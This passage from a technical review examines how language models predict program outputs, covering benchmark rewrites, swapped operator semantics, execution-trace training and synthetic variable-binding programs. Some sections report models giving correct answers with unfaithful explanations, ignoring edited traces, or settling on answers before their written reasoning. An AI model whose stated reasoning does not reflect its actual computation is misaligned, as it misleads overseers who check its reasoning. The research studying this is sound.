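Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, report much larger drops from rewriting. They used the 800 CRUXEval functions and 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, and made up to two altered versions of each program for every kind of rewrite. The rewrites gave variables random names such as `eAJMfVcq`, reversed comparisons, exchanged the branches of an `if`, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, or unrolled part of a loop. Unrolling takes the last one or two passes out of the loop and writes them separately. Applied to the summing loop, it gives something like this:

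```
xs = [2, 5, 4]
total = 0
i = 0
while i < len(xs) - 1:
    total += xs[i]
    i += 1
if len(xs) > i:
    total += xs[i]
print(total)
```

The loop now handles only the 2 and the 5, and the last two lines before `print` add the 4. The output is still 11.

Each model had to give the output and explain its reasoning. If it was wrong, most models could try again, up to five times. These are some of the results on LiveCodeBench:

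| Accuracy (%) | Original | Renamed | Unrolled | Unrolled ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 29.6 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 29.0 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 18.4 | 0.29 |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0 | 62.4 | 15.2 | 0.32 |
| GraniteCode 8B | 34.9 | 38.8 | 8.4 | 0.24 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 0.33 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude from drops of up to 70 points that even the best models lack a stable grasp of what programs do. The last column gives a reason to doubt this. All nine models in the study, from the weakest to the strongest, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score after unrolling, and the ratios on CRUXEval are similar. It would be odd for a rewrite to hurt such different models in the same proportion, unless the tool could unroll only about 30% of the programs and the score counted the rest as failures. The `rstrip`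 function from CRUXEval, for instance, has no loop to unroll. Under such scoring, a model whose predictions never changed would keep about 30% of its score, and a perfect model would end up near 30%, as Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 both do.

The renaming results look odd in the opposite direction, since random names raised the accuracy of eight of the nine models. Random names probably don't make programs easier to follow, so the likely reason is that each program had two altered versions and the score counted the program as correct if the model got either one right.

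The drop for Gemini 3 under renaming needs another explanation, as every function has names to change. Gemini 3 scored only 76.8% on the original CRUXEval items in these tests, against 99.1% in those by Spiess and colleagues, so something about the set-up was already causing many wrong answers before any renaming. GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the same items, even with several attempts, which fits the suspicion that its 99% depended on the published prompt.

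The rewrites by Spiess and colleagues give a more believable estimate of how much the form of code matters. Renaming lowered the scores of their 14 models by 4.3 points on average, or by just under 3 without GPT-5.2. The other rewrites lowered the score of Nvidia's Nemotron 14B by about 11 points and that of GPT-5 Nano by about 9, enough to show that these models depend partly on how the code is written.

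### Right answers with wrong explanations

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also examined how models justified their answers. One LiveCodeBench function starts with the set `{1}` and adds numbers to it `while len(arr) < n`. When n is 1, the condition is false from the start, so the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder quoted the condition, wrote that the loop would run once, added 2 to the set and answered 3. The model seems to have followed the usual pattern, in which loops do run, without checking the values.

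To find correct answers with flawed explanations, experts read every response that led to a correct prediction on LiveCodeBench. Three of them labelled each response without knowing which model had produced it. They judged the reasoning flawed in 55% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2 3B, 50% of those from Mistral 7B and 43% of those from GraniteCode, compared with 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 3% for Qwen3-Coder and 0.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Small models, at least, often predict the right output but give an explanation that doesn't lead to it.

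The labels may overstate how sound the models' reasoning is. One function checks whether a string matches the first letters of a list of words, and GraniteCode had to evaluate it for `['an', 'apple']` and `'a'`. The first letters make `'aa'`, so the answer is `False`. GraniteCode first said `True`. After learning that this was wrong, it said `False`, but incorrectly gave the first letters as `'an'`. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as sound reasoning reached after feedback, although the model had only two possible answers and had just been told that one was wrong. In another of their examples, Llama 3.2 lists two points in one range and four in another and gives the total as 7. The total is correct, but the model missed a point in the first range, so the points it listed add up to only 6.

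A bad explanation doesn't necessarily mean that the model computed its answer badly. In several published examples, the model writes its answer before explaining it, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. The model could have computed the output correctly in its activations and then described the process badly, or guessed the output and then described the program well.

### Variants of well-known algorithms

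La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, ran a test much closer to the summing example. They took five standard algorithms, implemented each in the form that appears most often on GitHub, removed the telling function names and paired each one with a slight variant. One pair adds up the numbers below n:

```
tot += i                            # standard
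tot += (i if i % 2 == 0 else -i)    # variant
```

For n = 5, the standard version returns 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and the variant returns 0 − 1 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 2. The other variants sorted in descending order, tested whether n + 1 is prime, computed the Padovan sequence instead of the Fibonacci sequence, and added up only the even numbers in a Collatz sequence.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the standard algorithms and much less accurate on the variants, even though all of them reasoned in writing. Telling them to simulate the code instruction by instruction helped only a little. This is fairly strong evidence that these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, relied on recognising the algorithm, but some pairs are more convincing than others. The Padovan function updates four variables at each step, compared with three for Fibonacci, and the alternating sum adds a test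 and a change of sign, so a model that simulated everything would probably do somewhat worse on both. The prime test is a better comparison because its variant only adds the line `n = n+1` before otherwise identical code, which should make simulation very little harder.

Every correct sorting algorithm returns the same list, so a model can skip the algorithm and just write the numbers in order. La Malfa and colleagues gave models eight sorting algorithms and found only a weak relation between an algorithm's complexity and the models' accuracy on it. On the longest lists, of 40 numbers, GPT-3.5-Turbo stopped tracing the code and just sorted the numbers. It did well on these lists while writing far less text than it did for shorter ones.

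In one case, the input to a bubble sort contained the number 58 four times, but GPT-3.5-Turbo returned a sorted list with only three 58s. Bubble sort only swaps neighbouring numbers, so it can't remove one. The model may have worked through the swaps and then miscopied the final list, but the missing 58 is easier to explain if it wrote a sorted list without working through the swaps.

A shortcut can also be more accurate than an attempt to simulate the code. On deeply nested loops, GPT-4 was clearly more accurate than Llama 3 70B. It also wrote less, apparently because it worked out a pattern and skipped to the result, while Llama tried to run each step.

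### Swapped and unfamiliar operators

Changing what the language means also removes familiarity. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote programs in a small C-like language and gave models a complete set of formal rules for executing them. In one altered version of the rules, pairs of operators swapped meanings, so that `+` subtracted, `-` added and `<` meant "greater than". A loop that starts with `total` at 0 and runs `total = total + x` for 2, 5 and 4 would then end with −11.

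In a second version, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. The computation stayed the same, but a model could learn what each symbol did only from the rules. The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. Below are results for 162 programs that the researchers adapted from code written by people, using one of two notations for the rules:

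| Final state correct (%) | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 32 | 29 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 31 | 26 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
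| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised Llama's accuracy from 29% to 75% under the ordinary rules and from 12% to 56% with unfamiliar symbols. It made no difference with swapped operators. Writing out the steps helps a model carry out a long computation, but a model that still treats `+` as addition will carry out the wrong one. An unfamiliar symbol has no ordinary meaning, so the model has to use the rule.

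The models could generally read the rules. In a preliminary test, most were nearly perfect at matching a single rule to one of five plain-English descriptions. Applying dozens of rules over a whole program is harder. The notation for the rules also made a large difference for some models. With swapped operators, QwQ scored 71% in the notation above but only 7% in a more detailed one that splits each computation into smaller steps. o3-mini did better with the more detailed notation, scoring 63% compared with 41%. The notation shouldn't matter this much if habit alone caused the errors.

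Swapping the operators barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, so a language model can override the usual meaning of `+`. But on long machine-generated programs, with a median length of about 800 lines, its accuracy fell from 69% under the ordinary rules to 26% with swapped operators and 49% with unfamiliar symbols.

These scores are an imperfect measure of variable tracking, because a model could bind every variable correctly and update it at the right moment, yet fail by adding where the rules required subtraction. The experiment is better evidence about whether models follow rules that conflict with their training, which most of them didn't do consistently in 2025.

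*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested models on a simpler task in the same language. The models had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. This time unfamiliar symbols lowered scores more than swapped operators did, with median losses of 32 and 19 points respectively on the programs adapted from human code.

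The choice of errors probably explains the reversal. The test used equal numbers of valid programs and each of five kinds of invalid ones. Two of the errors were a `break` or a `continue` outside a loop. The swap doesn't change those keywords, but the unfamiliar symbols replace them. The swap mainly affects division by zero, which occurs in only a sixth of the programs, so a model that ignored the new meanings might lose about 17 points.

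### Separating familiarity from difficulty

None of these studies varies how common an idiom is while keeping the executed operations the same. La Malfa and colleagues came closest, but their variants change both the operations and how common the idiom is. Rewrites that preserve a program's output have the same problem to a lesser degree. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop gives the model an index to update and compare, swapping the branches of an `if` adds a negation, and inserting code gives the model more to ignore.

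Renaming variables keeps every operation the same, but it changes how familiar the names are rather than how familiar the idiom is, and a good name can be a useful clue to what a function does. The Caucasian Albanian symbols also keep the operations the same, but the model has to look up each one in a long list of rules. They also break into more tokens than ordinary operators, so Marinov and colleagues chose new symbols that are one token each.

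A better-controlled experiment could compare `total += x` with `total = x + total`. For whole numbers, both lines read the same two variables, add them and store the same result. A researcher could count how often each form occurs in a large collection of public code, then test models on both forms using the same lists. If accuracy were lower for the rarer form across many such pairs, extra operations could not explain the difference. Unrolling the loop into `total += 2`, `total += 5` and `total += 4` on separate lines would show the effect of removing the loop while keeping the additions. Researchers can also compare the looped and unrolled versions inside a model, layer by layer.

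The experiment would also need loops like `total = x - total`, where treating the loop as the familiar summing idiom gives the wrong answer. If a model relies on the idiom, its mistakes on these loops should match the sum of the list far more often than chance. Accuracy on the two forms of addition can't distinguish simulating the loop from recognising it, because both give the correct answer.

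## Models that write out the program state step by step

When a model writes down a variable's value after every pass through a loop, researchers can check those intermediate values as well as the final answer. Nye and colleagues introduced the scratchpad in 2021, and later projects have repeated the idea with far more data. Researchers collect execution traces from many programs and train a model to predict them token by token. Given a new program, the model writes its own trace and takes the answer from the end.

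For the short program that copies `a` into `b` and then changes `a`, the trace looks like this:

```
a = 3       {a: 3}
b = a       {a: 3, b: 3}
a = 7       {a: 7, b: 3}
print(b)    {a: 7, b: 3}    prints 3
```

A model that treated `b` as another name for `a` would write `b: 7` on the third line, so the trace would show where the mistake began. Ordinary training on code rarely provides the values that variables take, because the text of a program doesn't usually include them.

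### Three trace formats

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, traced about 300,000 Python functions, with six inputs each on average, and used the traces to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The full format lists every variable after every line, as above. The compact format lists only the variables that have changed:

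```
a = 3       {a: 3}
b = a       {b: 3}
a = 7       {a: 7}
print(b)    {}              prints 3
```

In the single-state format, the model is given the program and the current state, and writes the next state. It then repeats this from the new state, without access to earlier ones. The text stays short however long the program runs, but each state has to include anything the model would otherwise need from the history. For example, in a loop over `('a', 'b', 'a')`, the value `'a'` could belong to the first pass or the last, so the state also includes a counter for each loop.

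They tested the formats on CRUXEval, on just under 100 functions with nested loops from the MBPP benchmark, and on two functions that can run for a very long time. One counts in binary. The other counts how many steps a number takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1.

| Correct outputs | CRUXEval | Nested loops | Collatz | Binary counter |
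|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 49.3% | 47.3% | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Full | 78.7% | 64.5% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Compact | 79.7% | 77.4% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Single state | 73.3% | 73.1% | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The model with no trace had also trained on output prediction, which raised Llama's CRUXEval score from 37.8% to 49.3%. Practice at the task therefore explains some of the gain, but writing the trace explains most of it. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed compact traces into a broader set of training examples and then asked for direct answers. The score was 38.8%, against 36.4% without the traces, so at this scale learning to write traces helped little when the model had to answer without one.

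The single-state format did worst of the three on CRUXEval, mainly because of strings. With this format, the model has to count from the start of the string to find the next character in a loop, whereas a model that can see the whole trace can continue from the character it used on the previous pass. The single-state format did best on long runs, with 14,055 correct predictions in a row for the largest input to the binary counter.

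That figure is surprising because the model got only 96.3% of individual states right on CRUXEval. If each step had the same independent chance of error, the model would complete a run of 8.3 lines, the average on CRUXEval, about 0.963<sup>8.3</sup> = 73% of the time, which matches its score. At that rate it would have almost no chance of completing 14,055 steps. The chance of error must therefore depend heavily on the operation. The model apparently makes very few errors when counting in binary, while most of its errors on CRUXEval came from picking characters out of strings and from basic string methods.

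Another version of the model learned to jump up to ten lines ahead in a single prediction. It predicted the destination line correctly 95.1% of the time, but longer jumps made variable values harder to predict. When it could choose its jump sizes on CRUXEval, it wrote only 2.9 states per program, but its accuracy fell to 60.8%. To jump, the model must work out the skipped values without writing them down, which it could evidently do for some short stretches of code, but not reliably.

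### Meta's Code World Model

*CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces of more than 120 million Python functions, along with traces of programming contest solutions and of tests from real software projects. The trace format resembles the compact one because it replaces every unchanged value with two dots.

To measure the effect of the traces, they trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding Python traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%. Input prediction improved much less, from 45.8% to 51.5%, as one might expect, since the traces always run from input to output. The share of real software problems that the models could fix barely changed, at 18.4% compared with 18.6%. Similarly, WizardCoder's training in writing code had not improved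 its ability to follow code.

The final 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.6% on output prediction when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote a full trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Reasoning took an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a trace. Before the last stage of training, which rewarded the model for solving mathematics and coding problems, traces scored higher than reasoning, at 87.3% against 83.3%. That stage raised the reasoning score by 11 points and barely changed the trace score, so much of reasoning's final lead probably comes from the extra training.

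Models can also train on traces rewritten in ordinary language. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite recorded traces as explanations, and discarded any whose final output no longer matched the real one. Adding these explanations to the training data raised the CRUXEval score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 48.5% to 75.5%, and of a 3-billion-parameter model from 37.5% to 68.0%. An explanation can use one sentence to cover a loop that reverses a string letter by letter. This saves a lot of text, but it trains the model to leave out intermediate states, which makes its work harder to check.

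### Strings and tokens

Rahmani examined the mistakes in Code World Model's traces. In this test, the model got 85.0% of CRUXEval right and ran out of space on 0.8%, usually because a loop produced too many states to write out. Most of its wrong answers were strings.

To test whether the data type or the structure of the programs caused the errors, Rahmani built programs that apply several functions in sequence, such as `f(g(h(x)))`. For seven data types other than strings, including lists, sets, dictionaries and single characters, the model got all ten programs right even with five functions. For strings, Rahmani first picked 15 functions that the model handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 75% with two functions, 58% with three, 39% with four and 25% with five. If the functions failed independently, a sequence of five should still succeed about 79%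 of the time, so combining them must cause additional errors.

Rahmani blames tokenization here too, because each step can change how the string splits into tokens. Putting hyphens between the letters of `qgjucy` gives `q-g-j-u-c-y`, which has the same letters but may share few tokens with the original. The model has to recover the characters from the tokens at each step, and mistakes build up.

This explanation is plausible, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues independently attribute errors in string indexing to inconsistent tokens. But it fits one of Rahmani's two examples poorly. The model had to search for `" B "` in `" BaB "` and wrongly reported a match. The first token of the search string isn't among the tokens of the longer string, so a model that only compared tokens would have correctly found no match.

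The comparison between data types is also uneven. The string functions include loops, letter shifts and repetitions that make the string longer, while the other types include functions as simple as `x and True`, or ones that return their input unchanged. Some of the difference could come from harder functions and longer values. The model shifted single characters along the alphabet without a mistake, so letter arithmetic alone isn't the problem. A fairer test would run the string functions on lists of letters separated by punctuation.

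Rahmani also rewrote the programs that the model got wrong, giving nested expressions their own variables and turning some string searches into loops over single characters. This raised the CRUXEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%, but the score for five string functions in a row rose only from 25% to 28%. The model retried only the programs it had failed, so its score could not fall, and these gains may be overstated.

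### Choosing the next line and updating the state

To write a trace, a model has to do two things at every step. It decides which line runs next, and it works out what that line does to the variables. Rahmani separated them with programs that shuffle five variables over and over, using lines like this one:

```
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d
```

Transformers should, in theory, struggle to track long sequences of shuffles in a single pass. Code World Model doesn't have to do this because it writes down all five values after every line, but its accuracy still fell sharply on sequences of more than 64 shuffles.

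The model usually went wrong by writing the wrong program line and then computing the correct values for that line. In one example, three variables had the values 6, 8 and 6, and the next line of the program was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, which gives 8, 6 and 6. The model instead wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`, followed by the values 6, 6 and 8, which are correct for the line it wrote. The error carried into every later state.

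Rahmani then inserted the correct line at each step and left the model to write only the values. After 128 shuffles, 90% of its final states were correct. If its errors were independent, this accuracy would mean about one faulty update in 1,200. Nearly all of the collapse in accuracy therefore came from errors in choosing the next line.

However, choosing the next line in these programs takes no reasoning about variables, since they contain no loops or branches. The model only has to keep its place among many similar lines and copy the next one. In a program with a condition such as `if total > 10`, the next line depends on the value of `total`, so an error in the state can make the model choose the wrong line. The updates were also made easier because the model had always written the values it needed immediately beforehand. Its success shows that it can apply one shuffle at a time very reliably,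 but is little evidence of whether it could carry five values through several lines without writing them.

Models may lose their place in a program mainly in long runs of similar lines. On CRUXEval, Copet and colleagues found that Code World Model wrote 96.9% of states and 96.5% of lines exactly right, so neither was clearly harder. The single-state Llama model got the next line right 99.5% of the time and the variable values right 97.7% of the time.

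### Mistakes in written reasoning

Most models have no special trace format and simulate programs in ordinary language. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, presented in 2026, introduces a test called CES, which checks whether such a simulation is coherent as well as whether its values are correct. Suppose a program adds 2, 5 and 4, and a model gives the running totals as 2, 7 and 12. If the model then answers 12, its simulation is coherent even though the answer is wrong. If it answers 11, the answer is right but the simulation is incoherent, which suggests that the model did not get 11 from its running totals.

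Across 16 models, 81.42% of simulations on HumanEval were coherent, and 46.92% of those ended in the right output, so only about 38% of all simulations were both coherent and correct. Strong models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 produced the most incoherent simulations, mostly because they took shortcuts from natural language, presumably from names and descriptions in the code. Stronger models may have more ways to reach an answer without following the program. *CoRE* (2026) reports a similar problem in eight leading models, which sometimes gave correct outputs without getting the intermediate states right.

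CES also compares a model's results on different tests of the same program, accounting for whether the tests follow the same path through the code. A model that could reliably simulate a path should usually succeed on other inputs that take the same path. In 48.87% of cases, however, the pattern of successes was no better than random, and in another 45.37% it was only weakly consistent.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examines how newer reasoning models fail. The study used 427 programs from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, each with twelve inputs: five ordinary ones, five at the limits of what the program accepts, and two invalid ones. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 85% and 98%, depending on the programs and the kind of input. The researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and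 sorted the errors into nine types.

Nearly half of the errors on valid inputs were mistakes in computation. In one case, Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 and carried the mistake into later steps. Such errors suggest the model was following the program but got a value wrong. Mistakes about conditions and loops were much rarer, at about 6%.

Two smaller groups, each about 8% of the errors, are more relevant to what a reader can learn from a trace. In one, the model skipped statements it should have executed, and in the other, it did the steps correctly but then gave an answer that didn't match them. Gemini, for example, correctly reached the string `aaayyyaba` but reported `aaayyyaab`, so a reader who checked only the steps would have expected a correct answer. Abdollahi and colleagues read only the reasoning that led to wrong outputs, so their counts don't measure how often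 a model reaches the right output through faulty steps.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

The large gains from writing traces show that the traces help, but a model could still ignore parts of them. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain* by editing the traces. Twelve models wrote traces for 788 CRUXEval functions and then predicted the outputs. If a trace was correct, the researchers changed one variable's value so that the trace implied a different output. If it was wrong, they replaced it with a correct one. They then asked the model for the output again to see whether it followed the new trace.

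| Answer agrees with the trace (%) | Original trace | Edited trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55 | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 47 | 43 |

The largest Qwen model agreed with its own trace most often and followed the edited one least often, probably because it can work out the output of a short function directly from the code. Its trace and answer would then usually agree because both are right. Llama 3.1 70B followed its traces much more consistently, so size alone doesn't determine how closely a model follows its trace.

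A model might also reasonably ignore an edit because the real program is still in its prompt, so a false value in the trace looks like a mistake to correct. Somov and colleagues told the models to trust the trace over everything else, but this left Qwen3 8B at 30% and raised Llama 3.1 8B only from 22% to 25%. The models also followed correct replacements less often than false edits, though one would expect the opposite if they were rejecting values that contradicted the program. But the replacements went to functions whose traces the model had originally got wrong, so these cases were probably harder.

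When the models passed the trace to a tool that computed the output, most of the gap between original and edited traces disappeared. From this, Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the gap generally comes from the difficulty of working out an answer from the trace, but that on CRUXEval, capable models had bypassed the trace. The tool test can't show which explanation is right, because a model only has to copy the trace into the tool. It does show that the models could read the edited values and pass them on when the task required it.

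*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined when nine open models settle on an answer, using seven reasoning benchmarks. The models often seemed to have settled on an answer internally before their written reasoning reached it, and then kept writing. These were general reasoning problems, so the result may not carry over to programs, where the answer can depend on the last line executed.

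The evidence that models use their traces is strongest for longer programs. In Rahmani's shuffling test, Code World Model's values followed the line it had just written, even when that line was wrong, so it was evidently using its own trace. On the binary counter, the Llama model that answered directly got one of nine inputs right, while the single-state version got eight. The single-state version probably could not have reached those answers without the thousands of states it wrote first. A CRUXEval function takes only a few steps, so a capable model can often answer correctly without a trace.

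A trace omits part of the computation even when the model depends on it. When Code World Model turns 6, 8 and 6 into 6, 6 and 8, the trace records the values before and after the shuffle, but not how the model's activations match each name to its old value and move that value to its new place.

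## Generated programs and the computation they require

Observing how a model matches a variable name to its value requires programs in which researchers control every token. CRUXEval is poorly suited to this, so most studies of model internals instead use programs generated by a short script. The script can generate hundreds of thousands of programs and compute every answer, but it can also introduce regularities that a model learns instead of the intended computation.

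### Controls

A generator might produce this counterfactual pair:

```
k = 3        k = 5
t = 8        t = 8
m = k        m = k
w = t        w = t
q = m        q = m
print(q)     print(q)
```

The left program prints 3 and the right one prints 5. Each answer is a single token, so a researcher can compare the scores for 3 and 5 after one forward pass. This is much harder with longer values. *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives the example of `ABCDEFGHIJKLmnop`, which a tokenizer like GPT-2's splits into seven tokens. A model would have to retrieve all seven to output that one value.

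The two programs have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up for patching. The new digit should differ from the other digits in the program. If the root constant (the 3 at the end of the queried chain) were changed to 8, a researcher who saw the answer 8 after a patch couldn't tell whether it came from the root or from `t`.

Researchers can change a digit to trace how a value moves through the model. They can also change a reference, for example by replacing `m = k` with `m = t`. This changes the answer from 3 to 8 but leaves all the digits the same, so patching shows where the model determines which variable to follow.

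The lines that set `t` and `w` are distractors. Without them, the program would contain only one digit, and a model could always answer correctly by copying it. A distractor can also branch off the relevant chain, as `w = k` would, but then `w` would also hold 3, and a model that followed the wrong name would still get the right answer. That mistake is detectable only when the distractor belongs to a separate chain that ends in a different digit.

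Across the whole dataset, the generator can also balance referential depth and randomise variable names. With equal numbers of one-hop, two-hop and longer questions, a model can't get a good average mainly from the short ones. Randomising names keeps a letter from revealing its place in the program; if the generator always used the alphabet in order, `c` would always be on line three.

### A shortcut that is right 63.6% of the time

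Even with these controls, a generator can reward a very simple rule. Consider one that writes three lines and asks for `c`:

1. Line 1 sets `a` to a random digit.
2. Line 2 sets `b` to `a` with probability 0.7, and otherwise to a new random digit.
3. Line 3 sets `c` to `a` or `b` with probability 0.35 each, and otherwise to a new random digit.

Suppose a model ignores the assignments and always answers with the digit on line 1. The value of `c` comes from that digit if line 3 copies `a`, or if line 3 copies `b` and line 2 copied `a`:

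0.35 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.595

In the other 40.5% of programs, `c` gets its value from a different random digit, which matches the first one a tenth of the time. The rule's accuracy is therefore

0.595 + 0.405 × 0.1 = 0.6355, or 63.6%.

Answering with the last digit in the program works even better. This rule can fail only when line 2 introduces a new digit and line 3 copies `a`, which happens in 0.3 × 0.35 = 10.5% of programs. The two digits match in a tenth of those programs, so a model could score 90.6% on this dataset with this rule, without following any assignments.

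Even when the depths are balanced, the first-digit rule is right for 63.1% of questions: 10% of one-hop questions, 79.2% of two-hop questions and all three-hop questions. A longer chain needs more lines, so its constant tends to come earlier. For the same reason, the model that Wu and colleagues trained could exploit the first lines of the 17-line programs, even though the depths were balanced.

The remedy is to spread the root constant evenly across the lines. In the next program, three lines introduce digits, and the generator chooses `a`, `b` or `c` with equal probability for the line after them:

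```
a = 4
b = 9
c = 2
d = b
print(d)
```

The first-digit rule is now right in 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 40% of programs, and so is the rule for any other line. These rules still do better than guessing because there are only three digits to choose from. With ten such lines, each holding a different digit, each rule is right 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

| Accuracy of the rule (%) | Three-line generator | Depths balanced | Root spread over three lines | Root spread over ten different digits |
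|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the first digit | 63.6 | 63.1 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Answer with the last digit | 90.6 | 93.1 | 40.0 | 10.0 |

Other clues can remain after this change. In the example, `b` is the only one of the three original names that appears again, so a model could look for the repeated name. Distractor copies such as `e = a` and `f = c` would remove that clue. No complete list of such rules exists, but a researcher can run the obvious ones on the dataset and compare the model's score with that of the best rule, which may be far above 10%.

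### Copying, updating and shuffling

Generated programs also differ in the kind of computation they require. Most belong to one of three types:

```
# copying chain
a = 3
b = a
c = b

# reassignment of one variable
x = 3
x = x + 4
x = x - 2

# permutation of several variables
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b, c = b, a, c
a, b, c = a, c, b
```

In a copying chain, each variable receives only one value, so the model never has to replace an old value with a new one. The answer is already in the text, and the model has to find it by dereferencing.

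Reassignment lets a variable have different values at different points in a program. In the example, `x` is 3, then 7, then 5. The model could reach 5 without representing the 7, since it can add 3, 4 and −2 in any order. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler case, a variable that each step either flips between 0 and 1 or leaves alone. One transformer layer can compute the final value, because attention can add up the flips and the MLP can check whether the total is odd. A right answer on either program is therefore poor evidence that the model tracked the intermediate values.

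With permutations, the order of the steps matters. The example first swaps `a` and `b`, then swaps `b` and `c`, and ends with 2, 3, 1. The same swaps in the opposite order would give 3, 1, 2. The model has to combine the swaps in a way that preserves their order, because counting how often each one occurs isn't enough to determine the result. The five-variable shuffles that Rahmani gave Code World Model are of this type.

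### Eight hops by single steps or by doubling

Order doesn't force a model to take one step at a time, and neither does a long chain. Take a chain of eight hops, from `h` back to the constant:

```
a = 3
b = a
c = b
d = c
e = d
f = e
g = f
h = g
print(h)
```

The simplest strategy is to follow one hop per layer. The first layer gets from `h` to `g`, the second to `f`, and the eighth reaches the 3. A model could also work forwards, copying the 3 to the next line at each layer, but the number of layers needed would still grow in proportion to the number of hops.

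The alternative is to double the distance at each layer. Every line starts with the name on its own right-hand side, which is one hop away. The line for `h` points to `g`, and the line for `g` points to `f`, so combining them takes `h` to `f`. All the other lines do the same at the same time. In the next layer, the line for `h` can use the two-hop result that the line for `f` has just stored:

| | The line for `h` now points to | Hops covered |
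|---|---|---|
| At the start | `g` | 1 |
| After one doubling | `f` | 2 |
| After two doublings | `d` | 4 |
| After three doublings | 3 | 8 |

Eight hops take three doublings because log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3. Sixteen hops would take one more doubling, while the step-by-step strategy would need eight more layers. Doubling needs fewer layers because the model works on every line in parallel, before it has read which variable the question asks about.

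In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied the same idea with sequences of letters. To make one hop, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter that followed it. They proved that a transformer with ⌊log<sub>2</sub> k⌋ + 2 layers can make k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. For eight hops this gives five layers, because set-up takes some layers in addition to the three doublings.

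They then trained transformers with two to six layers on up to 16 hops. Four-layer models did well up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight and six-layer models up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also matched intermediate results of the doubling method, so transformers can evidently learn this method. But these models were trained on many examples of every number of hops, and a language model trained on ordinary code may learn something different.

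Counting layers distinguishes the strategies only when the chains are long enough. A 12-layer model can follow four hops with either strategy. A 16-hop chain would be a better test, because a model that follows one hop per layer would have too few layers. On shorter chains, researchers have to examine the intermediate results. Halfway through the doubling method, the line for `h` holds a reference to `d`. A model that copies the value 3 forward would by that point have stored it on the early lines and would have nothing useful on the line for `h`.

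### Permutations of five elements

Doubling also works for permutations, because a model can combine neighbouring steps without first computing the values they act on. For four permutations, it can compute p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>p<sub>4</sub> at the same time and then combine the results. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can track any system with a finite number of states this way, in a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

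For some systems, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. With three objects, each arrangement can be described by two counts, swaps modulo 2 and rotations modulo 3, which a transformer can compute in parallel. Liu and colleagues proved that a similar decomposition exists for every solvable system, including permutations of up to four objects. The group of permutations of five objects, S<sub>5</sub>, has 120 members and is not solvable.

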